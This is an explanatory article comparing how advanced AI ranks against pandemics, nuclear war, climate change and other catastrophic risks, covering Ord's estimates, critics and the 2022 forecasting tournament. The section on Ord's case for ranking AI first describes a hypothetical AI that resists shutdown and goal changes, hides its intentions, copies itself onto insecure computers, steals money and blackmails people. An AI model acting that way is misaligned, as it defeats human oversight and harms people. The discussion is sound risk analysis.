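# How advanced AI ranks against pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other global catastrophic risks

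## What is compared when catastrophic risks are ranked

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does serious harm worldwide. Familiar examples are pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is now regularly listed with them. Scholars, forecasters, international bodies, AI researchers and the public have all ranked these risks, and their rankings differ. The usual reason for comparing the risks is that attention and money are scarce. Bostrom and Cirkovic argued in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that people who look at each risk alone may fixate on the one or two that have caught the public imagination. They may also support a precaution against one risk without noticing that it makes another worse.

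Before anyone can say where AI belongs in such an order, two things need settling: which outcomes count, and what quantity the order follows.

### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Bostrom and Cirkovic deliberately defined "global catastrophe" loosely, with no exact threshold. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, does not qualify. One that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion is a global catastrophe, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed. By this standard global catastrophes have happened many times, and their partial list includes the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

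*The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), a volume from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, uses a different threshold. It accepts any of three features: a sudden disaster that governments and the private sector together cannot control, significant harm at the global scale, or the failure of critical global systems. It also quotes the much lower threshold of the World Economic Forum, which runs a yearly survey of leaders about global risks. The Forum counts a risk as global if it could cause "significant negative impact for several countries or industries", so a banking crisis in a handful of countries would qualify.

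Existential risk is a narrower idea. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early or suffer "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" for a good future. Most later writers start from this definition. Extinction is one of the four classes of existential risk in the paper. In the other three, humanity stagnates permanently, for example after a collapse from which it never recovers; reaches its full technological capability, but in a bad form that cannot be fixed; or reaches it in a good form and later ruins its prospects.

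Extinction risk is narrower and covers only humanity dying out, though some studies also count a fall below a stated number of survivors. The terms are not always kept apart. In a 2022 law on global catastrophic risk, which appears in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), the US Congress used "existential risk" to mean human extinction alone. Beard and colleagues suggest treating extinction risk and existential risk as separate categories, which would avoid the confusion.

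The difference between existential and extinction risks matters most for outcomes that leave people alive. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes three. A nuclear war or a pandemic might reduce humanity to a small subsistence population that never regains advanced civilization. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction more likely. All three are existential risks but not extinction risks. A study that counts only extinction will therefore tend to rank nuclear war and climate change lower, since it is easier to imagine either leaving survivors than killing everyone.

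The non-extinction cases are also harder to judge. Bostrom expects that civilization would eventually be rebuilt even after a complete collapse, so anyone who forecasts a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail. A dictatorship poses a different problem. Greaves points out that soon after the takeover, nobody could be certain the regime would last, so if an existential catastrophe is defined by the actual loss of future value, nobody could yet say whether one had occurred. One remedy is to define it by the loss of *expected* value, which an observer can at least estimate at the time.

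### Five quantities a ranking can follow

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four common meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Rankings of catastrophes use five different quantities, only some of which are on that list.

Probability is the chance that a defined event happens within a defined period. Severity is the harm the event would do if it happened. (Bostrom and Cirkovic use "severity" more broadly, to include probability as well as how many people suffer and how badly.) Expected loss is probability multiplied by severity. By this measure, a 1% chance of a million deaths is as bad as 10,000 certain deaths, but a person who especially fears the worst outcomes will not accept that the two are equally bad.

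Perceived importance is what people report when surveyed about their worries, and it need not match any of the other quantities. Beard and colleagues distinguish the risks that most concern decision-makers from those that *should* concern them more, and focus on the latter. Some dangers are also easier to picture than others. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) contrasts a nuclear conflict or a catastrophic outbreak, which people can imagine as a concrete scene, with harm that builds up through many separate uses of AI and has no single defining moment. If that is right, surveys will understate slow harms relative to sudden ones, whatever their true size.

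The fifth quantity is priority for action, or how much good an extra dollar or year of work would do. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, breaks this into three factors. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that doubling present effort would solve. Neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources from one more dollar, which is larger when the present budget is smaller. Multiplying the three gives the expected good per extra unit of resources. A huge problem can still rank low if it is hard to solve. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health and has few institutes working on its causes, but which many scientists think is very hard to solve. A known weakness of the framework is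 that it tends to rank narrowly defined problems above broad ones. "Combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of it. "Engineered pandemics" could rank above "pandemics" in the same way.

### Two hazards in different orders

An invented example shows how much the choice of quantity matters. In a world of 8 billion people, hazard A has a 20% chance of happening over the next hundred years and would kill 1% of the population. Hazard B has a 0.4% chance of happening over the same period and would kill everyone.

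Risk A has a 20% chance of killing 80 million people, which gives 16 million expected deaths. Risk B has a 0.4% chance of killing 8 billion, which gives 32 million. A is fifty times as probable, but B has twice the expected deaths, so two people who agree on these figures can publish opposite rankings if one ranks by probability and the other by expected deaths.

Expected losses can also include future generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills 100%. He held that going from 99% to 100% is a far larger loss than going from peace to 99%, because it also removes everyone who would have lived afterwards. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people, it has room for at least 10^16 future lives. B's 0.4% chance of losing those lives is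 an expected loss of 40 trillion. If the world recovers fully from A, A's expected loss stays near 16 million, and B's lead grows from a factor of two to a factor of about 2.5 million.

Counting future lives widens B's existing lead in this example, but it can also reverse a ranking. If B's probability were 0.1%, its expected deaths among people now alive would fall to 8 million, fewer than A's, but counting future lives would again put B far ahead. The ranking depends just as much on the assumption of full recovery from A. If B's probability were still 0.4% but one in fifty occurrences of A led to a collapse without recovery, the chance of a permanent loss from A would be 2% of 20%, which is also 0.4%, and the two hazards would be roughly level.

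Moral philosophers disagree about whether to count future people in this way. Bostrom assumes in his sum that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Greaves notes that this fits naturally with a "totalist" view, on which the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. On "person-affecting" views, which roughly tie the badness of an outcome to the people it is bad for, it is much less clear how bad the absence of future people would be.

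The outlook period, the span of years that a ranking covers, can change the order even when people agree about ethics. Suppose A is equally likely in every decade, so that it has about a 2% chance in the next ten years. Suppose B depends on a technology that nobody has built yet, and only a hundredth of its probability falls in that decade. Expected deaths over ten years are then 1.6 million for A and 320,000 for B.

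| Measure | Hazard A | Hazard B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability over 100 years | 20% | 0.4% | A |
| Deaths if it happens | 80 million | 8 billion | B |
| Expected deaths over 100 years | 16 million | 32 million | B |
| Expected deaths over the next 10 years | 1.6 million | 320,000 | A |
| Expected loss over 100 years, future lives included | about 16 million | about 40 trillion | B |

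Someone who expected the technology within five years would move most of B's probability into the first decade, and B would lead in that decade as well. People disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive, so a ranking over a short period depends partly on their views about the speed of progress. For climate change, by contrast, Bostrom and Cirkovic judged in 2008 that greenhouse gas emissions posed no significant globally catastrophic risk over the next several decades, and that the concern was their build-up over many decades or centuries.

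Priority for action also depends on how much the world already spends on each hazard and what fraction of the expected deaths more spending would prevent. Suppose the world spends $10 billion on A, and doubling that would prevent a tenth of the expected deaths. This would avert 1.6 million deaths, or 160 per extra million dollars. Suppose it spends only $100 million on B, and doubling that would prevent a thousandth of the expected deaths. This would avert 32,000 deaths, or 320 per extra million dollars, so B would take priority. If doubling the spending on B prevented only one in ten thousand of the expected deaths, the figure for B would fall to 32 and A would take priority. For a danger that nobody has yet faced, any estimate of that fraction is close to a guess.

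### One label, several dangers

All of this assumes that everyone means the same thing by "hazard A", but people often mean different things by AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Because "malfunctions" covers two very different things, we split it in two here, which gives four kinds of AI risk.

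Misuse is people deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance in fraud, cyberattacks or weapons development. Accidents are failures of reliability, such as false information, faulty code or bad advice in a setting where mistakes have serious consequences. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. Slow social damage occurs when widespread use of AI weakens people's judgement, jobs or institutions over time.

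The causes and remedies differ. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that misuse can involve a system following its instructions accurately, in which case making AI more obedient does nothing to prevent it. The categories also overlap. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes active loss of control, where systems undermine human control, from a passive form, where people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their control lapses. The passive form could equally be classed as slow social damage.

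Researchers disagree about whether slow damage counts as an existential risk. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system ends humanity or its prospects, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions erode economic and political systems until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Much of the literature considers only the decisive hypothesis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) treats incremental AI development as an existential risk in its own right, and traces the idea to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom allowed that humanity's potential might erode over a long period. A forecaster who thinks a sudden takeover is unlikely may rank AI low without contradicting a survey respondent who ranks it high out of worry about fraud and unemployment.

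"Pandemic" is similarly ambiguous. It may mean a natural outbreak or an engineered one, caused by a pathogen that people made or altered. The volume that Bostrom and Cirkovic edited has separate chapters on plagues and biotechnology, but the plagues chapter also has a section on man-made viruses. The American law lists severe pandemics separately from threats from emerging technologies, so an engineered pandemic could go under either heading. It could also go under AI if an AI system helped design the pathogen, and the *International AI Safety Report* places such help under malicious use. Adding the figure for AI to the figure for pandemics may therefore count some deaths twice.

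### Where past frequencies help

Some hazards have a record of past events that helps researchers estimate how likely they are. Craters show how often large asteroids have struck the Earth, and telescopes sample the objects still in orbit, so the evidence constrains estimates of a catastrophic impact fairly tightly. The record for natural pandemics is rougher. The Black Death and the Spanish flu give some idea of how often an outbreak kills tens of millions, but no pandemic has come near to killing everyone, so a forecast of extinction has to extrapolate well beyond the data. Risk also depends on how much harm each event would do. Mani, Erwin and Johnson, in their chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, argue that the danger from natural hazards is growing because human society has become larger and more complex, so the same eruption would now do more harm.

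Bostrom also argues that because humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, one of them is unlikely to end the species in the next hundred years. The argument does not apply to new technologies, which people have "no track record of surviving".

Advanced AI has the least historical record of any major risk on these lists. Kasirzadeh notes that data for unprecedented risks of this kind can be scarce or unreliable, and the *International AI Safety Report* relies on laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theoretical analysis for the more speculative dangers. Less severe AI incidents are accumulating and bear on particular steps of the argument, such as whether systems evade oversight, but they cannot show how often catastrophes happen. Estimates therefore rest mostly on judgement. Bostrom and Cirkovic think it would be a mistake to leave such risks out for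 that reason, since the largest dangers may be among them. However, the lack of a record is not evidence that the probability is high. Without one, informed people can differ by factors of a hundred or more, with no agreed way to show who is wrong.

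## Toby Ord's table of existential risks

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) was an early attempt to collect such judgements. It asked participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008 for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Most respondents were academics who studied one or another of the risks. The paper gives the median answers but not the number of respondents.

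| Cause of deaths before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
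| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. AI ranks second from the bottom for a million deaths and joint first for extinction. Its medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, which suggests that respondents expected an AI able to kill a billion people to go on to kill everyone. By contrast, the median for natural pandemics falls from 60% for a million deaths to 0.05% for extinction.

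Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also expected bias, for instance because people tend to think a danger is likely when examples come easily to mind. Climate change was not on the list, though several respondents wrote that climate-induced disasters should have been.

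### The table and the kind of numbers in it

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford institute that published the survey, gave a fuller ranking in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. "Unaligned" AI is AI whose aims do not match human values.

| Source of catastrophe | Chance in the next hundred years |
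|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
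| Total | 1 in 6 |

Nanotechnology, which tied with AI in 2008, is now one of five dangers that share a 1 in 50 estimate for "other" human-made causes. Nobody had run an experiment that would justify ranking it lower, so the change probably reflects a shift in what researchers were worried about.

These are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly Ord believes something after studying it. He discussed them in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He thought it would be almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these risks and describe them only as "serious" or "severe", since readers could not tell whether he meant one in a million or one in ten. But he did not expect anyone who read his few pages on a given risk to feel compelled to accept his number. He intends the figures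 to show the right order of magnitude, and warns in the book that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe in the broad sense, not just extinction. He dates a catastrophe to its point of no return, so a collapse in the 2300s would count as a catastrophe of this century if warming this century made it unavoidable.

The figures also allow for the efforts Ord expects people to make to reduce the risks. If the world carried on mostly ignoring these dangers, he would put the total at about 1 in 3. He expects near misses with AI and engineered pathogens to alarm people into action, which lowers the total to 1 in 6. The ranking therefore depends partly on a political forecast, and someone who agreed with him about the technology but expected governments to do nothing would have higher numbers for the top of the table.

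Ord had better evidence for some entries than for others. For natural hazards, he put numbers on Bostrom's argument from humanity's record of survival. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion, so the true risk must be much lower. Ord puts it below 1 in 2,000 per century. For asteroids, he could also use telescope surveys. Astronomers think they have found all four near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, and none is on course to hit the Earth this century.

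The track record is less reassuring about natural pandemics, because air travel and dense populations help diseases spread. Ord thought modern medicine and humanity's wide dispersal roughly offset this. His figure for engineered pandemics is over 300 times higher, mainly because people in a weapons programme or a murderous cult may be trying to kill as many people as possible. Evolution, by contrast, favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host helps a pathogen only when it aids that spread.

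### The case for putting AI first

Ord gets his 1 in 10 figure for AI by multiplying two guesses. He puts the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at about 20%. He sets out the four steps of his reasoning in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), Nautilus's extract from the book.

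Ord begins by claiming that humans, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds, control their own future because of their mental abilities, which include communication, learning and teamwork. One possible objection is that if human power comes from millions of people cooperating over generations, one clever machine would not automatically have it. Ord answers that an AI system could copy itself many times and recruit people. He points out that Hitler and Stalin gained control of huge armies by using words to persuade others to fight for them.

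Ord next claims that AI may surpass those abilities. He relies on a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers, who on average gave a 50% chance that by 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. His own 50% estimate covers a longer period, so it is slightly more cautious.

The third step is that the aims of such a system may not match ours. Ord had in mind reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some results and punishing others. Human values are too complex to write down as a rule for giving rewards, and in 2020 nobody could reliably infer them from behaviour. People also disagree about values and change their minds. Some developers would be trying to build systems that win wars or make money rather than systems that copy human values.

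Finally, we may be unable to correct the mistake. A system that is trying to get as much reward as possible will get less if someone switches it off or changes its goals, so it has a reason to prevent both, and to hide this intention until people can no longer stop it. In one scenario Ord describes, the system hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more, steals money, and pays or blackmails people to act for it, all of which human criminals have already done.

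People disagree most about the last two steps, and the 20% depends on them. Ord's main evidence for the 20% is that the people trying to align AI with human values find the task extremely hard. However, people who choose that work were probably more worried than their colleagues to begin with. In the 2016 survey, half of the researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from human-level AI at 5% or more. Ord finds it remarkable that a field would believe this about its own goal, but 5% is a quarter of his figure. If we keep his 50% and replace his 20% with 5%, the risk from AI comes to 2.5%, which is below his figure for engineered pandemics.

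Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he would not find 2% for AI an unreasonable estimate, and that it would call for much the same action as 10%. AI's lead over engineered pandemics is therefore well within the uncertainty he accepts. Its lead over nuclear war and climate change is much more secure. Someone who accepted the 50% would need to be 99.8% sure of keeping control to lower the estimate of AI risk to 1 in 1,000. A 2022 tournament found that some forecasters are nearly that confident.

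The table has one line for AI, and it is unclear how much that line covers. The book concentrates on a system that seizes control, because Ord finds this the most plausible route to catastrophe, but it also mentions deliberate misuse and people gradually handing over more power. He did not claim that AI would cause extinction, since a hostile system might keep people alive if it found them useful or interesting. His 10% and the 2008 survey's 5% therefore measure different outcomes, and we cannot treat the gap as a rise in concern.

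### Why climate change comes far lower

Ord began the book expecting to show that climate change could not be much of an existential risk, but found this harder than he had thought. He could not entirely rule out a "moist greenhouse" effect that would cause about 40°C of warming, although he considers it very unlikely. Permafrost and deposits of frozen methane under the sea each hold more carbon than humanity has ever emitted. Scientists expect any large release to take centuries but cannot put firm limits on it.

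Ordinary warming could also turn out worse than headlines suggest. In 2020 the standard range for climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, was 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with only a two-thirds chance that the true value was in that range. Within that range, one or two doublings would warm the world by 1.5°C to 9°C.

Ord's estimate is low because he thinks even extreme warming is unlikely to permanently destroy humanity's potential. He looked at models of up to about 20°C of warming and found that substantial areas, such as coasts and high plateaus, would remain habitable. Life there would be far worse, and most people might die, but he knew of no mechanism that would kill everyone or prevent civilization from ever recovering. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans without causing even a regional collapse.

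Ord's 1 in 1,000 is mostly an allowance for mechanisms that nobody has thought of. Nuclear weapons had existed for almost forty years before scientists described nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Ord thinks people were right to fear the weapons even before then.

The table also leaves out most of the indirect harm. Ord uses "risk factor" for something that makes other existential catastrophes more likely. His main example is war between great powers, and he thinks removing the threat of it would cut the total risk by about a tenth, or more than one percentage point. He guessed between 0.1% and 1% for climate change as a risk factor. He also suggested that the strain of moderate warming on governments might raise the biggest risks by a tenth. A tenth of his combined figures for AI and engineered pandemics is about 1.3 percentage points, which is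 above the top of his range and more than ten times the table's entry for climate change. With this indirect risk included, AI would still rank far above climate change, but its risk would be less than ten times as large, instead of a hundred times.

### What Ord changed in 2024

In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said whether each of the main risks had gone up or down. He gave no new figures because his earlier estimates were heavily rounded and no risk had changed enough to alter them.

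He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were heading for somewhere between the two lowest of the four standard pathways, far from the worst one, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity to 2.5°C to 4°C. The lower emissions path was partly the result of climate policy, while the narrower range reflected better knowledge of the danger, not a change in its size. Ord may have softened this verdict later. After an unusually hot stretch worldwide and a reader's comment about worrying new data, someone who appears to be Ord replied in the online discussion of the talk that "mixed" was perhaps a better summary for climate.

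Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on reducing nuclear risk, had stopped funding it. Ord had kept his original figure low partly because nobody knew how existing arsenals could cause extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

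He saw no clear rise or fall in the risk from pandemics. Covid had exposed weak institutions, and spending on defence against the next pandemic was disappointing even afterwards. But several vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years. He also worried that language models would help more people make dangerous pathogens.

His verdict on AI was mixed too. In 2020 he had been thinking of game-playing systems that learned to win without any knowledge of human values. Language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong, so the difficulty now is getting them to act on those values. Ord also saw some safety in the fact that language models are not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals by taking actions), though he expected people to build agents out of them, as they since have. He thought the race between the largest technology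 companies would push developers to take more risks, but he welcomed governments' sudden interest in AI. In August 2026, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he returned to the question behind his 50% estimate and listed 14 mistakes that people make when they predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks.

### Thorstad's criticism

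The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that estimates like these are often too high by orders of magnitude. He examines the pandemic figures in Part 13 of his blog series *Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad 2023). Ord argues that as biotechnology gets cheaper, the number of people who could make a terrible weapon grows by a factor of thousands or millions, which raises the chance that one of them wants to kill everyone. Thorstad objects that considerations like this may show that the risk is growing but do not justify an estimate of 1 in 30, and that many specialists doubt a pathogen could do so much damage.

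Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. Some readers also objected that Thorstad's evidence about what specialists believe came from only a few groups. But Ord had already conceded that his text does not compel readers to accept his numbers. Thorstad is right that the support is thin, though this does not mean the true risk is small. The two also disagree about where to start. Thorstad holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, while Ord replies that a "skeptical" starting point near zero is itself a strong claim. Before looking at the details, he would put the chance of humans losing control to a more intelligent AI somewhere between 5% and 95%.

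The estimate depends heavily on that starting range. Suppose someone thinks that 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% are equally plausible values for that chance. The average is 2.8%, about a seventh of Ord's 20%. The example partly supports Ord, because the highest value alone supplies nine tenths of the average, so taking it seriously at all keeps the estimate well above zero. It also partly supports Thorstad, because we can't determine from the evidence which range to begin with.

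Thorstad also describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which the dangers that are hardest to check get the largest estimates. Arden Koehler, one of Ord's interviewers, made a similar point to him in 2020, and Ord agreed that there was a strong connection. He explained that a long record lets us show that a risk is low, so dangers without one keep their high estimates. He added that these estimates could also change the most with new evidence. On this account, the highest estimates in the table partly reflect how little we know about those dangers. That is a reason to study AI and engineered pandemics first, but a weak reason to be sure they are the most dangerous.

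Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates like Ord's, if correct, tend to weaken the case for reducing the risk. The argument extends a model that Ord developed with Thomas Adamczewski. In the simplest version, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk. Humanity can expect about five more centuries if the risk is 1 in 6 per century, and 999 if it is 1 in 1,000. Removing all the risk from the present century alone would extend the expected future by exactly one century in both cases, because a larger risk gives us more to remove but also leaves less of a future to save.

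Ord avoids this result because he does not expect the risk to stay constant. He thinks humanity will either fail within a few centuries or bring the risk down and keep it down, and in the second case surviving this century could secure an enormous future. The case for action then depends on a forecast of lasting safety, for which there is even less evidence than for the table's estimates. Thorstad's argument affects how much we should spend on existential risks as a whole, but not the order in which Ord ranks them.

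### "Climate Endgame" and the neglected extremes

Other critics think Ord's figure for climate change is too low. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that researchers at the Cambridge centre behind *The Era of Global Risk* rated the danger much higher than he did, largely because of its indirect effects. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) make the fullest case for this concern in *Climate Endgame*, where they argue that scientists have neglected the worst outcomes. The IPCC has noted that few studies estimate the total global damage from warming of 3°C or more, and its own reports cover such temperatures less than their likelihood warrants. Kemp and colleagues attribute this neglect to the focus on international targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, and to a scientific culture that favours caution.

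They give four reasons for concern:

- Climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of many past societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions.
- It could set off other disasters, such as wars or the spread of disease.
- Several strains at once, such as lost land, food shortages and economic damage, could combine until whole systems fail together. On a medium-high scenario, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million now.
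- A hotter world might be unable to recover from some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

The fourth reason is the most direct challenge to Ord, since he relies on recovery to keep climate change low in the table. He replies to arguments of this type that two independent events, each with a 1 in 100 chance, have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening together. A double catastrophe therefore adds little risk unless one event makes the other more likely, which is the case according to the second reason. Nobody has shown how strong the connection is, and Ord said in 2020 that he would welcome attempts to work it out.

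The two sides also interpret the climate evidence differently. Kemp and colleagues point out that total emissions up to 2022 had followed the worst standard pathway most closely, though they accept that cheap renewable energy may change this. They give an 18% chance that climate sensitivity is above 4.5°C, while Ord cites the IPCC as 95% confident that it is below 5°C. For both to be right, most of that 18% would have to fall between 4.5°C and 5°C.

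John Halstead's book-length report *Climate change and longtermism* is more optimistic. It estimates that current policy will most likely lead to around 2.7°C of warming, with about a 5% chance of 4°C, and that the chance of 6°C has fallen from over 10% to well below 1%. Kemp and colleagues would answer that low emissions do not rule out extreme warming, because thawing permafrost, dying forests or changes in cloud cover could warm the planet further, and many models omit these effects.

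"Climate Endgame" does not offer an alternative to Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000. It treats the damage from climate change as a case of "deep uncertainty", where nobody can assign objective probabilities, and describes the usual definition of existential risk as too ambiguous for scientific work. It defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as the food supply. Climate change could meet that definition without coming near Ord's threshold, so a reader could accept most of the paper and still accept Ord's estimate for climate change.

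## The 2022 forecasting tournament on human extinction

Ord's table records one philosopher's judgement. Ezra Karger, an economist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, wanted to know whether a large group of informed people would give similar numbers. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalls finding almost no earlier work in which the same people estimated all the main risks using the same definitions. The closest was a survey at a conference, probably the 2008 one in Oxford, where people wrote down their answers very quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger and Tetlock help to run, therefore held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) between June and October 2022.

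### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Superforecasters are people who have made unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, such as who will win an election next year. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, 14 in biological risks and 13 in nuclear weapons, and about 15 studied existential risk in general. "Expert" is a loose label, as Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts eight graduate students among the 14 biological specialists and warns against treating the group as representative of its field.

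The institute recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, which probably attracted people who were already worried. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These figures come from the full report, as quoted by a reader in the online discussion of the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

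Participants began by forecasting alone. The organisers then formed separate teams of superforecasters and of experts. In the third stage they merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words of explanation. The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone answered the ones about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as AI progress and the spread of nuclear weapons.

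Rewarding accuracy was difficult because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored until then, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. For questions that ran past 2030, the institute used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those whose predictions came closest earned the best scores. This rewards people for understanding the views of others, but those people may or may not be more accurate forecasters. Participants could also win cash prizes for the explanations and comments that their teammates voted most useful.

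The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. "Extinction" included any fall in the world population to below 5,000. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the results in *The Extinction Tournament* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that any event in recorded history would count as a catastrophe, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests killed people over decades. Unlike Ord's estimates, the extinction forecasts exclude a collapse that humanity survives but never recovers from.

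### The order of the risks

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. In the expert columns, each row comes from specialists in that risk, except the last row, which covers all the experts.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
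| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Of the risks listed, both the experts and the superforecasters thought AI was the most likely to cause human extinction. The experts also thought it was the most likely to cause a catastrophe, but the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause one.

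Dividing each extinction figure by the catastrophe figure beside it shows why. The result indicates roughly how often forecasters expected a catastrophe of that kind to go on to kill nearly everyone, though the ratio of two medians need not match any individual's view. For superforecasters it is about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons and 0.2% for natural pathogens. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe, but that an AI catastrophe, if it happened, was about ten times as likely to kill nearly everyone. The experts' ratios are 25% for AI and 7% for nuclear weapons.

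The difference is mainly due to survivors. Forecasters said that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people in the Arctic or on isolated Pacific islands were unlikely to be targeted. Alexander suggests that AI ranked higher because it could hunt survivors down. Many participants doubted that it would make the effort. One team noted that the Sahara alone has two million inhabitants, and that uncontacted peoples probably number about ten thousand, twice the threshold for extinction. Another compared people in remote places to raccoons, which pose too little threat to be worth exterminating. The 2008 survey had the same figure for a billion deaths from AI as for extinction, so the 2022 forecasters were much more willing to imagine an AI disaster with survivors.

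The expert columns need some care because the forecasts for different risks come from different groups. The AI figures come from about 30 AI specialists and the nuclear figures from 13 nuclear specialists, and specialists may overrate the danger they chose to study. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* provides a partial check for nuclear weapons. Experts from other fields also gave 8% for a nuclear catastrophe, but their figure for extinction, 0.19%, was lower than the nuclear specialists' figure.

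The pathogen figures are even less reliable. The institute's funders worried that open discussion of how to kill billions of people with a disease might spread dangerous ideas, so participants answered these questions only in private surveys before and after the tournament. Just seven biological specialists completed the later survey. Williams reports that every group considered biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but the specialists' figures were 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear weapons. The first figure comes from seven respondents and the second from 13, which is too few to really tell which of the two risks ranked second.

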